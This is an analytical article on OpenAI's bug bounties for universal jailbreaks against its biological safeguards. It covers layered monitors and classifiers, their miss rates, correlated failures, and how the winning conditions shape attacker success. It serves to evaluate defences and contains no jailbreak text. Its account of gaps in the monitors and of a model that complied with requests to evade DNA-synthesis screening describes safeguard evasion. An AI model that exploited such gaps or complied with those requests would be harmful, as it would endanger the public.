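# OpenAI's bio bug bounties: paying researchers to find universal jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and later models

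## Why OpenAI pays outsiders to attack its biological safeguards

OpenAI pays approved outside researchers who find a single input that gets past a model's safeguards and makes it answer a fixed set of questions about biological and chemical hazards. It first offered $25,000 in July 2025 for defeating ChatGPT agent's safeguards. It has since made the scheme a standing private programme and raised the prize to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

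Such an input is a jailbreak: something written to make a model give help that its developer has trained it, or set up its surrounding systems, to withhold. A jailbreak that works for one forbidden request may well fail for the next. A universal jailbreak works across a whole range of them, and the attacker does not have to redesign it each time, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts it in defining the term. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

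Developers look for jailbreaks by red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Red teamers are usually staff, contractors or invited specialists who are paid for their time. In a bug bounty, the company announces what it wants outsiders to break and pays only those who report a qualifying flaw.

Bug bounties come from software security, and they suit language models less well. When a researcher reports that a web server leaks passwords, an engineer can usually find the faulty code, change it and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no single one of them is the mistake. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so the same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the answer it gets may be detailed, vague or wrong. Somebody therefore has to decide how often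 an attack must work, and how bad the result must be, before it counts. In a separate bounty for safety problems in its products, OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked AI agents only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time.

A developer can retrain the model or adjust a filter until a reported jailbreak stops working, and still not know how many similar jailbreaks work. OpenAI acknowledges that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

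### Why biology, and why universal jailbreaks

The bounty grew out of how OpenAI classified the biological risk of its models. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model is rated High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out research in many steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but would treat the launch as High as a precaution. Three weeks later, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the slower reasoning model inside GPT-5.

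Under the framework, this label means OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, must be satisfied that they do. For ChatGPT agent, the group worked from a confidential report, and the system card is a public summary of that report.

To decide what the safeguards had to stop, OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists mapped out how someone might go from wanting a biological weapon to having one, and where a model could help. Their main worry was a novice trying to acquire or make a known biological threat. They also considered experts, whom a model might help to modify or deploy such a threat. They concluded that either kind of attacker would have to keep coming back to the model over weeks or months.

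That conclusion explains why the prize is for universal jailbreaks. If a project needs hundreds of answers, a method that reliably produces them helps far more than one lucky answer. OpenAI accordingly calls preventing universal jailbreaks the core of its work in this area. The reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but it rests on assumptions about who the attackers are and how hard they will try, which OpenAI says it will revisit. Someone might also piece together dangerous knowledge from many individually harmless answers without any jailbreak, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks would not detect that.

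### The safeguards on ChatGPT agent

All the safeguards use the same classification of biological content. The top category is help with weaponization, which has almost no legitimate use. The next is high-risk "dual use" biology, meaning practical help with designing, modifying or growing self-replicating agents, which could be useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers. General explanations that would not equip anyone to run an experiment count as low risk.

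The first safeguard is training the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and to keep its answers on dual-use topics too general to act on. OpenAI changed this training for GPT-5. It says a model taught only to comply or refuse is brittle when a user hides the purpose of a request. That approach suits biology especially badly, since a question may be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in detail. The newer method, called safe-completions, trains the model on whether its output is safe and puts less weight on guessing what the user intends.

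OpenAI tested how well ChatGPT agent refused dangerous biological requests without its other safeguards. On prompts from experienced red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, who were trying to extract forbidden material, 87.9% of its responses were safe, so roughly one prompt in eight got something it should not have. An earlier and less capable model, o4-mini, scored 77.9%. ChatGPT agent scored 96.9% on a second set, which resembled real traffic but which OpenAI had filtered down to borderline and high-risk requests. Because both sets consist of hard cases, the results don't measure the failure rate for ordinary users, but they do show how often the other safeguards are needed to stop an unsafe response to such prompts.

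Next, a small, fast topic classifier separates biology content from everything else and passes it on for closer inspection. OpenAI tuned the classifier to a recall of at least 0.95, meaning that it catches at least 95% of biology content, and measured its recall at 0.960. About 4 in 100 pieces of biology content therefore get no closer inspection at that point. Its precision was 0.737, so about a quarter of what it flags is not biology, but the only consequence of that error is another check.

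A reasoning monitor does the closer inspection. This second model works out which category of the classification a response belongs to and whether the user may see it. It was tested on difficult material labeled by biology experts, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor and cases on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Its recall was 0.838 and its precision 0.647, so it missed about 16 of every 100 responses it should have caught, and about 35 of every 100 it flagged were legitimate. A false alarm can keep a proper answer from a student or a working biologist, but OpenAI deliberately chose to block too much rather than let dangerous content through. Precision depends on the mix of material tested, so the 0.647 is a poor guide to how often the monitor interferes with everyday questions.

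The classifier and the monitor run on all ChatGPT agent traffic and check the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answer. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tested the product before launch, warned that relying so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use created a potential single point of failure. It also thought this monitoring was more robust than checking final answers alone, since the reasoning may reveal how the model interprets the purpose of a request.

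OpenAI backs up its automatic checks by reviewing conversations and banning accounts. Software and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for people trying to build a weapon. OpenAI bans those users, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts and may tell the police in extreme cases. It tested this process on two days of red-team traffic. Every red teamer active on those days ended up in the high-risk review queue, and staff banned their accounts. That is encouraging, but people paid to attack a model all day are about the easiest users to catch. Someone who spread the same questions over several months would be harder to spot.

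### What the layers add up to

Multiplying these figures together would not give a valid overall failure rate, because they come from different test sets. The 0.879 for model refusal comes from prompts by expert red teamers, the classifier's 0.960 from a machine-labeled sample resembling everyday traffic, and the monitor's 0.838 from a collection of hard cases.

Suppose all the same that the three figures applied to one batch of 1,000 hostile requests, and that each layer failed independently of the others. The model would give an unsafe response to 121 of them. The topic classifier would overlook about 5 of those responses and send 116 to the monitor, which would block 97 and miss 19. Altogether 24 dangerous answers would reach the user, or 2.4%. (The classifier and the monitor form one barrier here and not two, because the monitor never sees what the classifier overlooks. The real system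 checks both questions and answers, which gives it more than one chance.)

If the safeguards don't fail independently, their individual scores can't determine how many dangerous requests get through. On the same figures, the classifier and monitor together would miss about 196 of every 1,000 dangerous items. Anywhere from none to all of the 121 requests that beat the model could be among those 196 and get through.

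Ordinary users would find the overlap only by accident, if at all, while an attacker searches for it. There is some reason to expect an overlap, since the model and the monitor are both language models from the same company, working from the same classification, and what confuses one may confuse the other. Figures that OpenAI published a year later for GPT-5.6 also suggest that failures overlap. On biology, its monitoring system caught 87.7% of high-risk cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the model's output. If those two checks had failed independently, both would have missed about 1.3% of cases. The reported overall recall was 94.8%, which means the system missed 5.2%, about four times as many. This comparison assumes that the three percentages describe the same conversations and that a flag from either check counts as a catch, which is the natural reading but not a certain one.

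Repetition also helps the attacker. At a success rate of 2.4%, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 91% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer. Bans reduce this risk by limiting how many attempts a person gets. A universal jailbreak undoes much of that protection, because an attacker who has one no longer fails repeatedly and so leaves fewer blocked requests for a reviewer to notice.

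OpenAI can score each layer on examples it already has, but it cannot easily find inputs that nobody there has thought of and that defeat every layer at once. The bounty pays outside researchers to find them. The GPT-5 bounty required the winning prompt to get its answers "without prompting moderation", so it had to get past the model and the monitors at the same time. Reported jailbreaks go to the team that confirms and fixes such flaws after release.

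### How the safeguards have changed since 2025

For GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, OpenAI kept the basic arrangement and added activation classifiers to the two more capable models, Sol and Terra. These classifiers track patterns in the numbers inside the model while it is composing an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. The older topic classifier still runs alongside them. OpenAI also trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so that the layers would be less likely to fail together.

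On the most severe biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's own responses were safe 94.3% of the time, slightly below the 95.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But it was much less likely to refuse harmless questions about advanced biology, answering 98.9% of them compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. These percentages come from newer tests, so they aren't comparable with the 2025 figure of 0.879.

The most recent account is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI now states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold in biology, whereas in 2025 it had only treated its models as if they might. It says that it has applied its strongest safeguards yet, and that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant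 to jailbreaks.

Production safeguards can hide a model's failure to refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio, which assesses AI models for biological risk, tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, some with the biology classifiers switched off. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to their orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request even without the classifiers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. With the full production safeguards on, the system blocked all of them, so anyone testing the finished product on that task, as bounty hunters do, would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on its own. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals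 still matter because a jailbreak can get around the classifiers, and because OpenAI may switch them off for customers it trusts.

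## The terms of each bounty, from ChatGPT agent to the standing programme

OpenAI has published four sets of terms for the bounty, each about a page long. In the first three rounds, outsiders began testing only after OpenAI had released the model, so those bounties played no part in the decision to launch. Testing began twelve days after release for ChatGPT agent, about six weeks after for GPT-5 and a few days after for GPT-5.5.

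### ChatGPT agent: ten questions and one prompt

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) came out on 17 July, the day ChatGPT agent launched, and the later versions mostly edit its wording. Entrants had to find one universal jailbreaking prompt that would get ten "bio/chem safety questions" answered from a clean chat, meaning a new conversation with no earlier messages. This prevented them from preparing the model over many messages and presenting only the last one as the jailbreak. OpenAI has not published the questions.

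OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all ten questions. It offered another $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts, such as a separate jailbreak for each question. It might also pay smaller sums for partial wins, at its discretion. The two fixed prizes totalled $35,000, no matter how many teams succeeded.

Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They and any collaborators needed existing ChatGPT accounts and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. OpenAI also invited people from its list of trusted biology red teamers. Applications closed on 29 July, the day testing began, and OpenAI announced no end date for testing.

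| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Standing programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 17 July 2025 | 25 August 2025 (portal); 5 September (announcement) | 23 April 2026 | 9 July 2026 |
| Model and product | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5; no variant or product named | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6, plus GPT-5.5 until 27 July; no product named for GPT-5.6 |
| Questions | Ten, bio/chem | Ten, bio/chem | Five, bio | A "predefined biosafety challenge"; no number given |
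| Winning condition | One prompt, all questions, clean chat | The same, "without prompting moderation" | Same as GPT-5, with five questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats the challenge |
| Top prize | $25,000, first winner | $25,000, first winner | $25,000, first winner | $50,000; no mention of "first" |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000, first team | $10,000, first team | None listed | None listed |
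| Smaller awards | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary | Discretionary |
| Applications | 17–29 July 2025 | 25 August–15 September 2025 | 23 April–22 June 2026 | Rolling, no closing date |
| Testing | From 29 July 2025, no end date | From 16 September 2025, no end date | 28 April–27 July 2026 | No end date for GPT-5.6 |
| Access | Application or invitation | Application or invitation | Application or invitation | Application; GPT-5.5 applicants need not reapply |
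| Confidentiality | NDA on prompts, outputs, findings and communications | Same | Same | NDA; coverage not spelled out |

Anyone checking these terms should look at the date on the page, because OpenAI keeps the ChatGPT agent terms and the July 2026 terms at very similar web addresses and has overwritten its April 2026 announcement with the July text. The April terms are still available on the portal where researchers apply.

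### GPT-5: three added words

For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the ten-question format and the prizes, but required the winning prompt to work "without prompting moderation". Entrants could no longer argue, as the earlier wording allowed, that the model had answered a question even though a monitor then flagged the answer or cut it off.

OpenAI did not explain why it added them. It may have been clarifying what it had always meant, since ChatGPT agent also had monitors and an answer that never reached the user would hardly count. OpenAI also did not define "moderation". A visible block surely counts, and a silent flag that sends the conversation to a reviewer might too. If it does, OpenAI would have to check its records before declaring a winner, because the entrant could not see the flag.

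The scope was "GPT-5 only", but GPT-5 contained more than one model. The one OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology was gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI did not say whether a jailbreak that worked only on a faster, weaker model would win. Such a jailbreak would presumably be less useful to an attacker, because the model would give worse help.

The deadline seems to have moved as well. When applications opened on 25 August, LatestLY (2025), an Indian news site, gave the closing date as 8 September. Both the announcement of 5 September and the portal entry, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), give 15 September. OpenAI probably extended the window by a week shortly before it was due to close. It gave no reason, but it may have had too few suitable applicants.

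### GPT-5.5: five questions in a coding product

The third version changed more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the portal's copy of the April terms, limits the test to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, the desktop application for OpenAI's coding agent. It also cuts the number of questions from ten to five and drops the $10,000 prize.

Getting one prompt through five questions is easier than getting it through ten if the questions are equally hard, but they may not be. OpenAI could have kept the five that best separated a real universal jailbreak from a lucky one, or written new ones, and nobody outside the company can check. The questions also went from "bio/chem" to "bio", but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, still puts biological and chemical risks in a single category with shared protections. So from April the bounty seems to have tested a narrower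 range of subjects than the safeguards are supposed to cover.

The choice of Codex Desktop is harder to interpret. A coding agent can run programs and work through long tasks, so OpenAI may have been most worried about a biology jailbreak there, or it may just have wanted every entrant to attack the same setup. A result from Codex Desktop may not hold in ChatGPT or for customers who reach the model through their own software. OpenAI acknowledges that its thresholds for acting against accounts differ between products for GPT-6 Astra. If the same was true for GPT-5.5, a jailbreak that went unpunished in one product might get its user banned in another.

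After OpenAI dropped the $10,000 prize, a team that beat all five questions with five different jailbreaks could receive only a discretionary award. OpenAI may have dropped the prize because of its view that universal jailbreaks matter most, or because it had come to expect skilled testers to find separate jailbreaks fairly often and did not want to pay a fixed amount for them. OpenAI has not said whether either explanation is right.

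The application window was longer, at 60 days compared with 12 for ChatGPT agent and 21 for GPT-5, and OpenAI told applicants who missed the first cohort that it might still take them in a later one. The first cohort had 90 days for testing, from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, a German news report from the week of the launch. Someone who applied on the last day, 22 June, would have had five weeks, minus the time OpenAI took to vet them.

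### July 2026: a standing programme and a doubled prize

On 9 July 2026, while GPT-5.5 testing was still under way, OpenAI turned that bounty into what it calls an ongoing private programme. Every earlier round had also been limited to people OpenAI had accepted, so the more important change is that the programme is ongoing. OpenAI takes applications continuously, and people who had applied for GPT-5.5 did not need to apply again. In principle, researchers it has already vetted can now start testing a new model straight away, whereas GPT-5 had been public for weeks before anyone in the bounty could start.

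The application appears to have become shorter. OpenAI asks for name, affiliation and experience, and no longer mentions a 150-word plan. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) adds that the form asks for the applicant's country and lists Pakistan as an option.

OpenAI raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000, for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, without saying why. Perhaps nobody had won the smaller reward, though the wording of the terms supports this only weakly. Under the April terms, only the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 could earn the main prize. If that rule still held in July, doubling the prize eighteen days before testing closed made sense only if it was still unclaimed. But the July announcement offers the money for "a universal jailbreak", without the word "first", so OpenAI may have started paying every winner. In that case, someone could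 have won before the increase. It is also unclear whether someone who had won before 9 July would receive the difference, or whether one jailbreak that beat both models would earn $50,000 or $100,000.

OpenAI said the two models overlapped because it wanted to honour the GPT-5.5 scope as originally announced. For the other changes, it has given only the general aim that appears in every version, to strengthen its safeguards for advanced biological capabilities.

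The July terms are the least specific of the four. OpenAI refers to a "predefined biosafety challenge" without giving the number of questions, and it does not repeat the requirements about a clean chat and moderation. It probably carried them over from April, since it describes the new programme as an evolution of the old one. Consistent with this, Pakistan Today reports that separate workarounds for individual questions still don't count as a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also does not say which of the three GPT-5.6 models entrants must beat, which was similarly unclear for GPT-5. The choice of model affects the difficulty, since the smallest, Luna, launched without the activation classifiers that protect Sol and Terra.

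### What the public terms leave out

None of the four versions explains how OpenAI grades an answer. In the first three, the prompt must "successfully answer" the questions, which could mean anything from not refusing to giving a protocol that an expert thinks would work in a laboratory. OpenAI also does not name the judges or mention any way to appeal against their decision.

It also sets no public limit on attempts. An entrant could run the same prompt two hundred times and get a full set of answers only once. OpenAI gives no minimum success rate here, though it sets one for hijacked agents in its separate safety bounty. Pakistan Today reports that the jailbreak must bypass the protections "consistently", but OpenAI's announcement does not use that word, and nobody has specified what success rate it would require.

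"From a clean chat" could mean that the entrant opens one new conversation and asks all the questions in turn, or opens a new one for each question. In a single conversation, each dangerous answer becomes part of the text that the model and the monitor process next, which could make the model more likely to comply or the monitor more likely to flag the conversation. OpenAI called the 2025 challenge "ten-level", which suggests that entrants had to clear the questions in order, but the company did not elaborate.

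Bounty entrants need a ChatGPT account and will use it to send many forbidden requests, so under the ordinary rules many of them would be banned before they got far, as happened to the red teamers in OpenAI's own trial. OpenAI must either exempt them or give them some other way to continue. If it exempts them, they face weaker defences than a real attacker, who has to worry about losing the account.

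Accepted researchers may well receive fuller rules after signing the NDA, but outsiders can't tell from the public terms exactly what a winner would have achieved.

### Whether the bounty has moved on to GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but on 29 October its bounty page still listed only GPT-5.6 as in scope. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. There is no public sign that the bounty has been extended to either model or that its terms have changed since July. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised other rewards in November, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, but that increase applies to its security testing and is no evidence of a larger biology prize.

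OpenAI may still have changed the scope privately. In July it said the programme covered its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, and promised to communicate later changes "to our researchers", who are bound by the NDA. Other outsiders did test GPT-6 Astra. The system card describes jailbreak testing by four private red-teaming organisations and a safeguard assessment by SecureBio, but its account of this testing does not mention the bounty.

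If the public scope is accurate, entrants are attacking a model that differs considerably from OpenAI's current ones. OpenAI ran a fixed set of biology jailbreaks against several models with the production safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of the attacks seeking high-risk help and 10.3% of those seeking the most severe kind. GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3% and 98.2%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so training on the same attacks can't fully explain its results.

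A jailbreak that works against GPT-5.6 could therefore easily fail against GPT-6 Astra, and failed attempts against GPT-5.6 would reveal little about how well the newer models resist attack. OpenAI trains new activation classifiers for each model, and it adjusted the refusals again for GPT-6.2 Astra. The results should carry over best to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper models that OpenAI released on 22 September with the same safeguards it had described for GPT-5.6. Both are still new models, though, and GPT-6 Sol resisted 85.8% of the high-risk attacks that had nearly always worked on its predecessor.

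## Deciding what counts as a win, and what that says about robustness

To win the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties, a researcher had to get answers to every question with one prompt, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. Each of these four requirements makes the bounty harder to win and matches something a real attacker would want.

### What each part asks of an attacker

The one-prompt rule stops an entrant from writing a new jailbreak for each question. An attacker with a prompt that worked on all the questions could reuse it and share it with people who have no skill at jailbreaking.

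OpenAI's fullest explanation of why reusable jailbreaks matter is about hacking. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would get worse work from the model for exponentially more effort. But the effort grows exponentially only if one failure ruins all the earlier steps. In a 50-step project where each new jailbreak works 90% of the time, an attacker who has to start again after every failure needs about 1,900 tries on average. An attacker who can repeat only the failed step needs about 56. Someone asking for laboratory advice can usually repeat the question. Needing a new jailbreak each time would slow a biology project down and risk more bans, but the effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of questions.

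The prompt must also work on every question. That standard makes more sense if the questions follow the critical steps of an attack than if they just sample forbidden topics, and OpenAI has not said which they do. When OpenAI mapped how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus, it labelled a step critical if weaponization requires it, many types of attacker would face it, and AI could do much of the work. Failing at such a step would slow an attacker down badly or end the attempt. If the questions follow those steps, nine answers out of ten could still leave an attacker stuck, so it makes sense to pay only for all ten. If they just sample forbidden topics, nine answers are nearly as alarming as ten.

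If a jailbreak works from a clean chat, an attacker whose account OpenAI closes can paste the same text into a new one, whereas someone who depended on a long conversation would have to rebuild it. The drawback of requiring a clean chat is that the bounty ignores attacks that develop over a conversation. OpenAI tests those in other ways. For GPT-6 Astra, it used automated attackers that read the model's answers and changed their approach from turn to turn, though it ran them against the model alone, without the production classifiers.

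An attacker needs to receive the answer and avoid attention, and the moderation rule covers both. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker using ChatGPT agent might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the model's reasoning, or in the record of the agent's actions, before the system blocked the final answer. It thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

However, the rule applies only to the finished prompt, not to the search for it. Before GPT-5 came out, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI responded that creating it would in practice have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. An entrant who found the same jailbreak could still have won, as long as the final version ran without triggering anything. A win therefore shows that someone could use a jailbreak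 without being detected, but an ordinary user might still have been caught while developing it, and OpenAI is relying in large part on that.

### One prompt or one strategy

The bounty page for ChatGPT agent asks for "one universal jailbreaking prompt". In the system card published the same day, OpenAI describes researchers trying to climb a "ladder" of several steps with "a single jailbreak strategy". These tests differ because an entrant using one prompt keeps the same text and changes only the question, while a strategy could produce differently worded text each time.

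Suppose a researcher has a reliable method but must adapt the wording to each of the ten questions. This is a universal jailbreak by the system card's description, worth $25,000, but by the bounty page it looks more like ten prompts, for which OpenAI offered $10,000. The GPT-5.6 card defines a universal jailbreak as one that an attacker need not redesign for each request. That definition falls somewhere in between, because changing a few words is arguably not a redesign.

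The two versions also imply different attackers. Anyone can copy a prompt, so a universal prompt is especially worrying in the hands of a novice, who is the main concern under OpenAI's High threshold. Using a strategy takes some skill, but a skilled attacker who spends months on a project will adapt the wording, and may get past a system that resists every fixed prompt. OpenAI's threat model emphasizes persistence, so it seems to fit the strategy better. A fixed prompt is much easier to judge, since OpenAI's staff can paste it in and see what happens, which may be why the public terms use the narrower word, "prompt".

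The word "ladder" also suggests that the questions build on one another, as the steps of a real project would. This is weak evidence that they are critical steps, since "ladder" might only mean that the questions get harder.

### Why OpenAI considers the remaining risk acceptable

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI starts from its estimate that causing severe harm would take weeks or months of probing, and accepts that people may discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. It gives three reasons for thinking it has reduced that risk enough: such jailbreaks will be hard to find, people who try to get the material may be banned or reported to the police, and OpenAI expects to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks through the bounty and its rapid remediation programme and then respond to them.

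OpenAI repeated the argument almost word for word for GPT-5, adding that it could ban developers who build on the model, as well as users. By July 2026 it stated the central premise more cautiously. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to the project, which frequent refusals or bans would disrupt. It is less concerned about one response getting past one layer.

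The rest of the argument depends on the weeks-or-months estimate, which could go out of date. OpenAI says several things might alter its projections, including unexpectedly capable public models and changes in the number and regulation of cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. A more capable model could give fuller answers, so an attacker would need fewer of them, and an agent could carry out many steps after a single request. OpenAI is already preparing for models at the next level of its framework, Critical, which includes models that can complete the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. One successful request to such a model might be all an attacker needs, and then there would no longer be a good reason to worry mainly about reusable jailbreaks.

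The third reason covers only jailbreaks that people discover publicly, which OpenAI expects to respond to, but attackers have every reason to keep theirs secret. The bounty helps with secret jailbreaks only if honest researchers tend to find the same ones as attackers, or if fixing the ones they report also blocks others. Both are plausible but hard to check. OpenAI also searches production traffic for jailbreaks, which might catch a secret one, though least reliably when it triggers no flags.

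Using the bounty to judge the safeguards is also somewhat circular, because OpenAI counts the bounty as one of them. Testing began only after launch, so OpenAI was relying on what it expected the bounty to find.

### The definition of robustness behind the argument

OpenAI claims that with its safeguards in place "users cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", but it also admits that universal jailbreaks may exist. Together, these statements imply that OpenAI counts a system as robust if no attacker of the kinds it considered can get enough forbidden help, for long enough, to cause severe harm before OpenAI stops them.

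This claim is much weaker than saying that no input will produce a forbidden answer, so one jailbreak does not refute it. Whether it holds depends on how many useful answers the project needs, how fast a jailbreak supplies them and how long it keeps working. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 300 useful answers and an attacker with a universal jailbreak gets ten a day. The jailbreak has to last 30 days. If OpenAI notices and fixes it after seven days, the attacker has 70 answers and needs four more jailbreaks that work as fast and last as long. If a better model cuts the requirement to 60 answers, the first jailbreak is enough, even though the safeguards are as hard to beat as before.

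So a win in the bounty would show OpenAI that a qualifying jailbreak exists, but not how long one would keep working if used in secret, which on this definition matters at least as much. A win would still be a serious warning, because the argument depends on such jailbreaks being hard to find. If several researchers won within days, the argument would be difficult to defend.

### How good a jailbreak has to be

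Suppose a prompt has a 90% chance of getting each question answered, independently of the others. Its chance of clearing all ten questions is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With five questions, it is 59%. To have an even chance of winning in one run, the prompt needs a 93.3% chance of success on each question if there are ten, or 87.1% if there are five.

OpenAI has not published a limit on attempts, and repeated attempts greatly improve a weaker prompt's chance of success. The table shows the chance of getting a full set of answers in one run and at least once in twenty runs.

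| Chance of success on each question | Ten questions, one run | Five questions, one run | Ten questions, twenty runs | Five questions, twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3% | 2% | 47% |
| 70% | 3% | 17% | 44% | 97% |
| 80% | 11% | 33% | 90% | over 99% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

A prompt that works half the time on each question will almost never clear all ten in a single run, and has only an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 200 runs. With five questions, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 200 runs. If OpenAI accepts a single clean run, then cutting the set to five in April 2026 made the bounty far easier to win with a mediocre jailbreak, but only modestly easier with an excellent one.

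OpenAI may not accept a single successful run as proof. In the ChatGPT agent card, it says the aim is to find out whether a "reproducible" universal jailbreak exists, so it presumably reruns promising prompts. If it required a full set of answers three times in a row, a prompt with a 90% success rate on each question would pass only 4% of the time with ten questions, and 21% with five. A test that strict would reject jailbreaks that would be very useful to an attacker. Requiring success in half of all runs would be more sensible, and would correspond to the per-question success rates of 0.933 and 0.871 above.

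These figures assume that all the questions are equally hard. If a jailbreak works 99% of the time on nine questions and 30% of the time on the tenth, its average success rate is about 92%, but its chance of clearing all ten is 27%. If it had that same average rate on every question, the chance would be 44%. The chance of clearing all ten can never be higher than the chance on the hardest question, so one hard question can decide the outcome. OpenAI's choice of which five questions to keep, or which new ones to write, could therefore have mattered more than the number of questions.

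Independence is a fair assumption if the entrant opens a new chat for each question, because nothing in one chat affects the next except the account's record. It is a poor one if all the questions go into the same conversation, where an early success may make later ones likelier. If four conversations in five go well, with a 99% chance of success on each question, and the fifth goes badly, with a 54% chance, the prompt still succeeds on each question 90% of the time overall. But it now succeeds on all ten questions in 72% of runs, compared with 35% under independence, and on all five of a five-question set in 77%, compared with 59%. When successes cluster like this, the number of questions hardly matters. If failures were instead spread out so that each ten-question run failed on exactly one question, a different one each time, the prompt would still succeed on each question 90% of the time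 but would never win.

A real attacker doesn't need to get all ten answers in one run. Someone with a prompt that works half the time could ask each question up to five times and would have about a 73% chance of getting all ten. In this respect the bounty is harder than the real task. In another it is easier, because OpenAI judges the entrant's answers, while a novice attacker who gets several answers to one question may have no idea which is right.

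OpenAI reports the effect of repeated attempts better in its test of GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns. It allows the attacker a set number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one. It then shows how the success rate changes as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this measure. A bounty can't show this change unless the company records and publishes how many attempts people made.

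### What a win or a near miss would prove

Clearing the set is only limited evidence that a jailbreak is universal. If the questions were a random sample of everything the safeguards forbid, and a prompt cleared ten out of ten on the first try, we could be 95% confident that it would work on at least 74% of such requests. For five out of five, that lower bound would be 55%. The evidence would be weaker if the entrant needed many runs to succeed.

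The questions are also not a random sample, since OpenAI chose them and keeps them fixed. Entrants who work on the same few questions for weeks may find a prompt that works on those questions and few others. OpenAI could guard against this by testing a winning prompt on questions the entrant has never seen, but it has not said whether it does.

A near miss can be more serious than it looks. If the questions are independent, a prompt that succeeds on each one 90% of the time would get all ten answered, and so win, in only 35% of runs, but it would get at least eight answered in 93%. Eight good answers would be valuable to an attacker for many purposes. OpenAI can pay for near misses at its discretion, which gives it a way to learn about such jailbreaks, but an outsider who hears only that nobody won the main prize would not know they existed.

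The main prize also reduces the quality of the answers, which is a matter of degree, to a yes or no. A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Experts also disagree about where to draw the line between harmless and harmful biology, which OpenAI lists among its remaining risks. OpenAI believes its policy errs on the side of caution. If so, some answers that break its rules would be little help to an attacker, and the bounty's judges have to decide whether those answers count.

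OpenAI judged jailbreaks from outside testers of GPT-5.6 by a looser definition first and a more demanding one afterwards. At first, a jailbreak counted as universal if it produced forbidden output on multiple examples, which staff graded against set criteria. OpenAI then tried the attacks that passed on longer tests of hacking ability to see what they let the model accomplish. It has not described an equivalent second stage for the bio bounty. One reason may be that a computer can check whether a hacking task succeeded, while checking an answer about laboratory work requires an expert or an experiment too dangerous to run.

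### Dangers outside the winning condition

An attacker who used a different jailbreak for each question would fail the test but could still get every answer. OpenAI thinks that having to find a new jailbreak for each question slows an attacker down and gives its reviewers more to notice. That is probably true for a novice working alone, but it is less convincing for a group that includes one good jailbreaker, particularly if new jailbreaks take hours to find and the project takes months.

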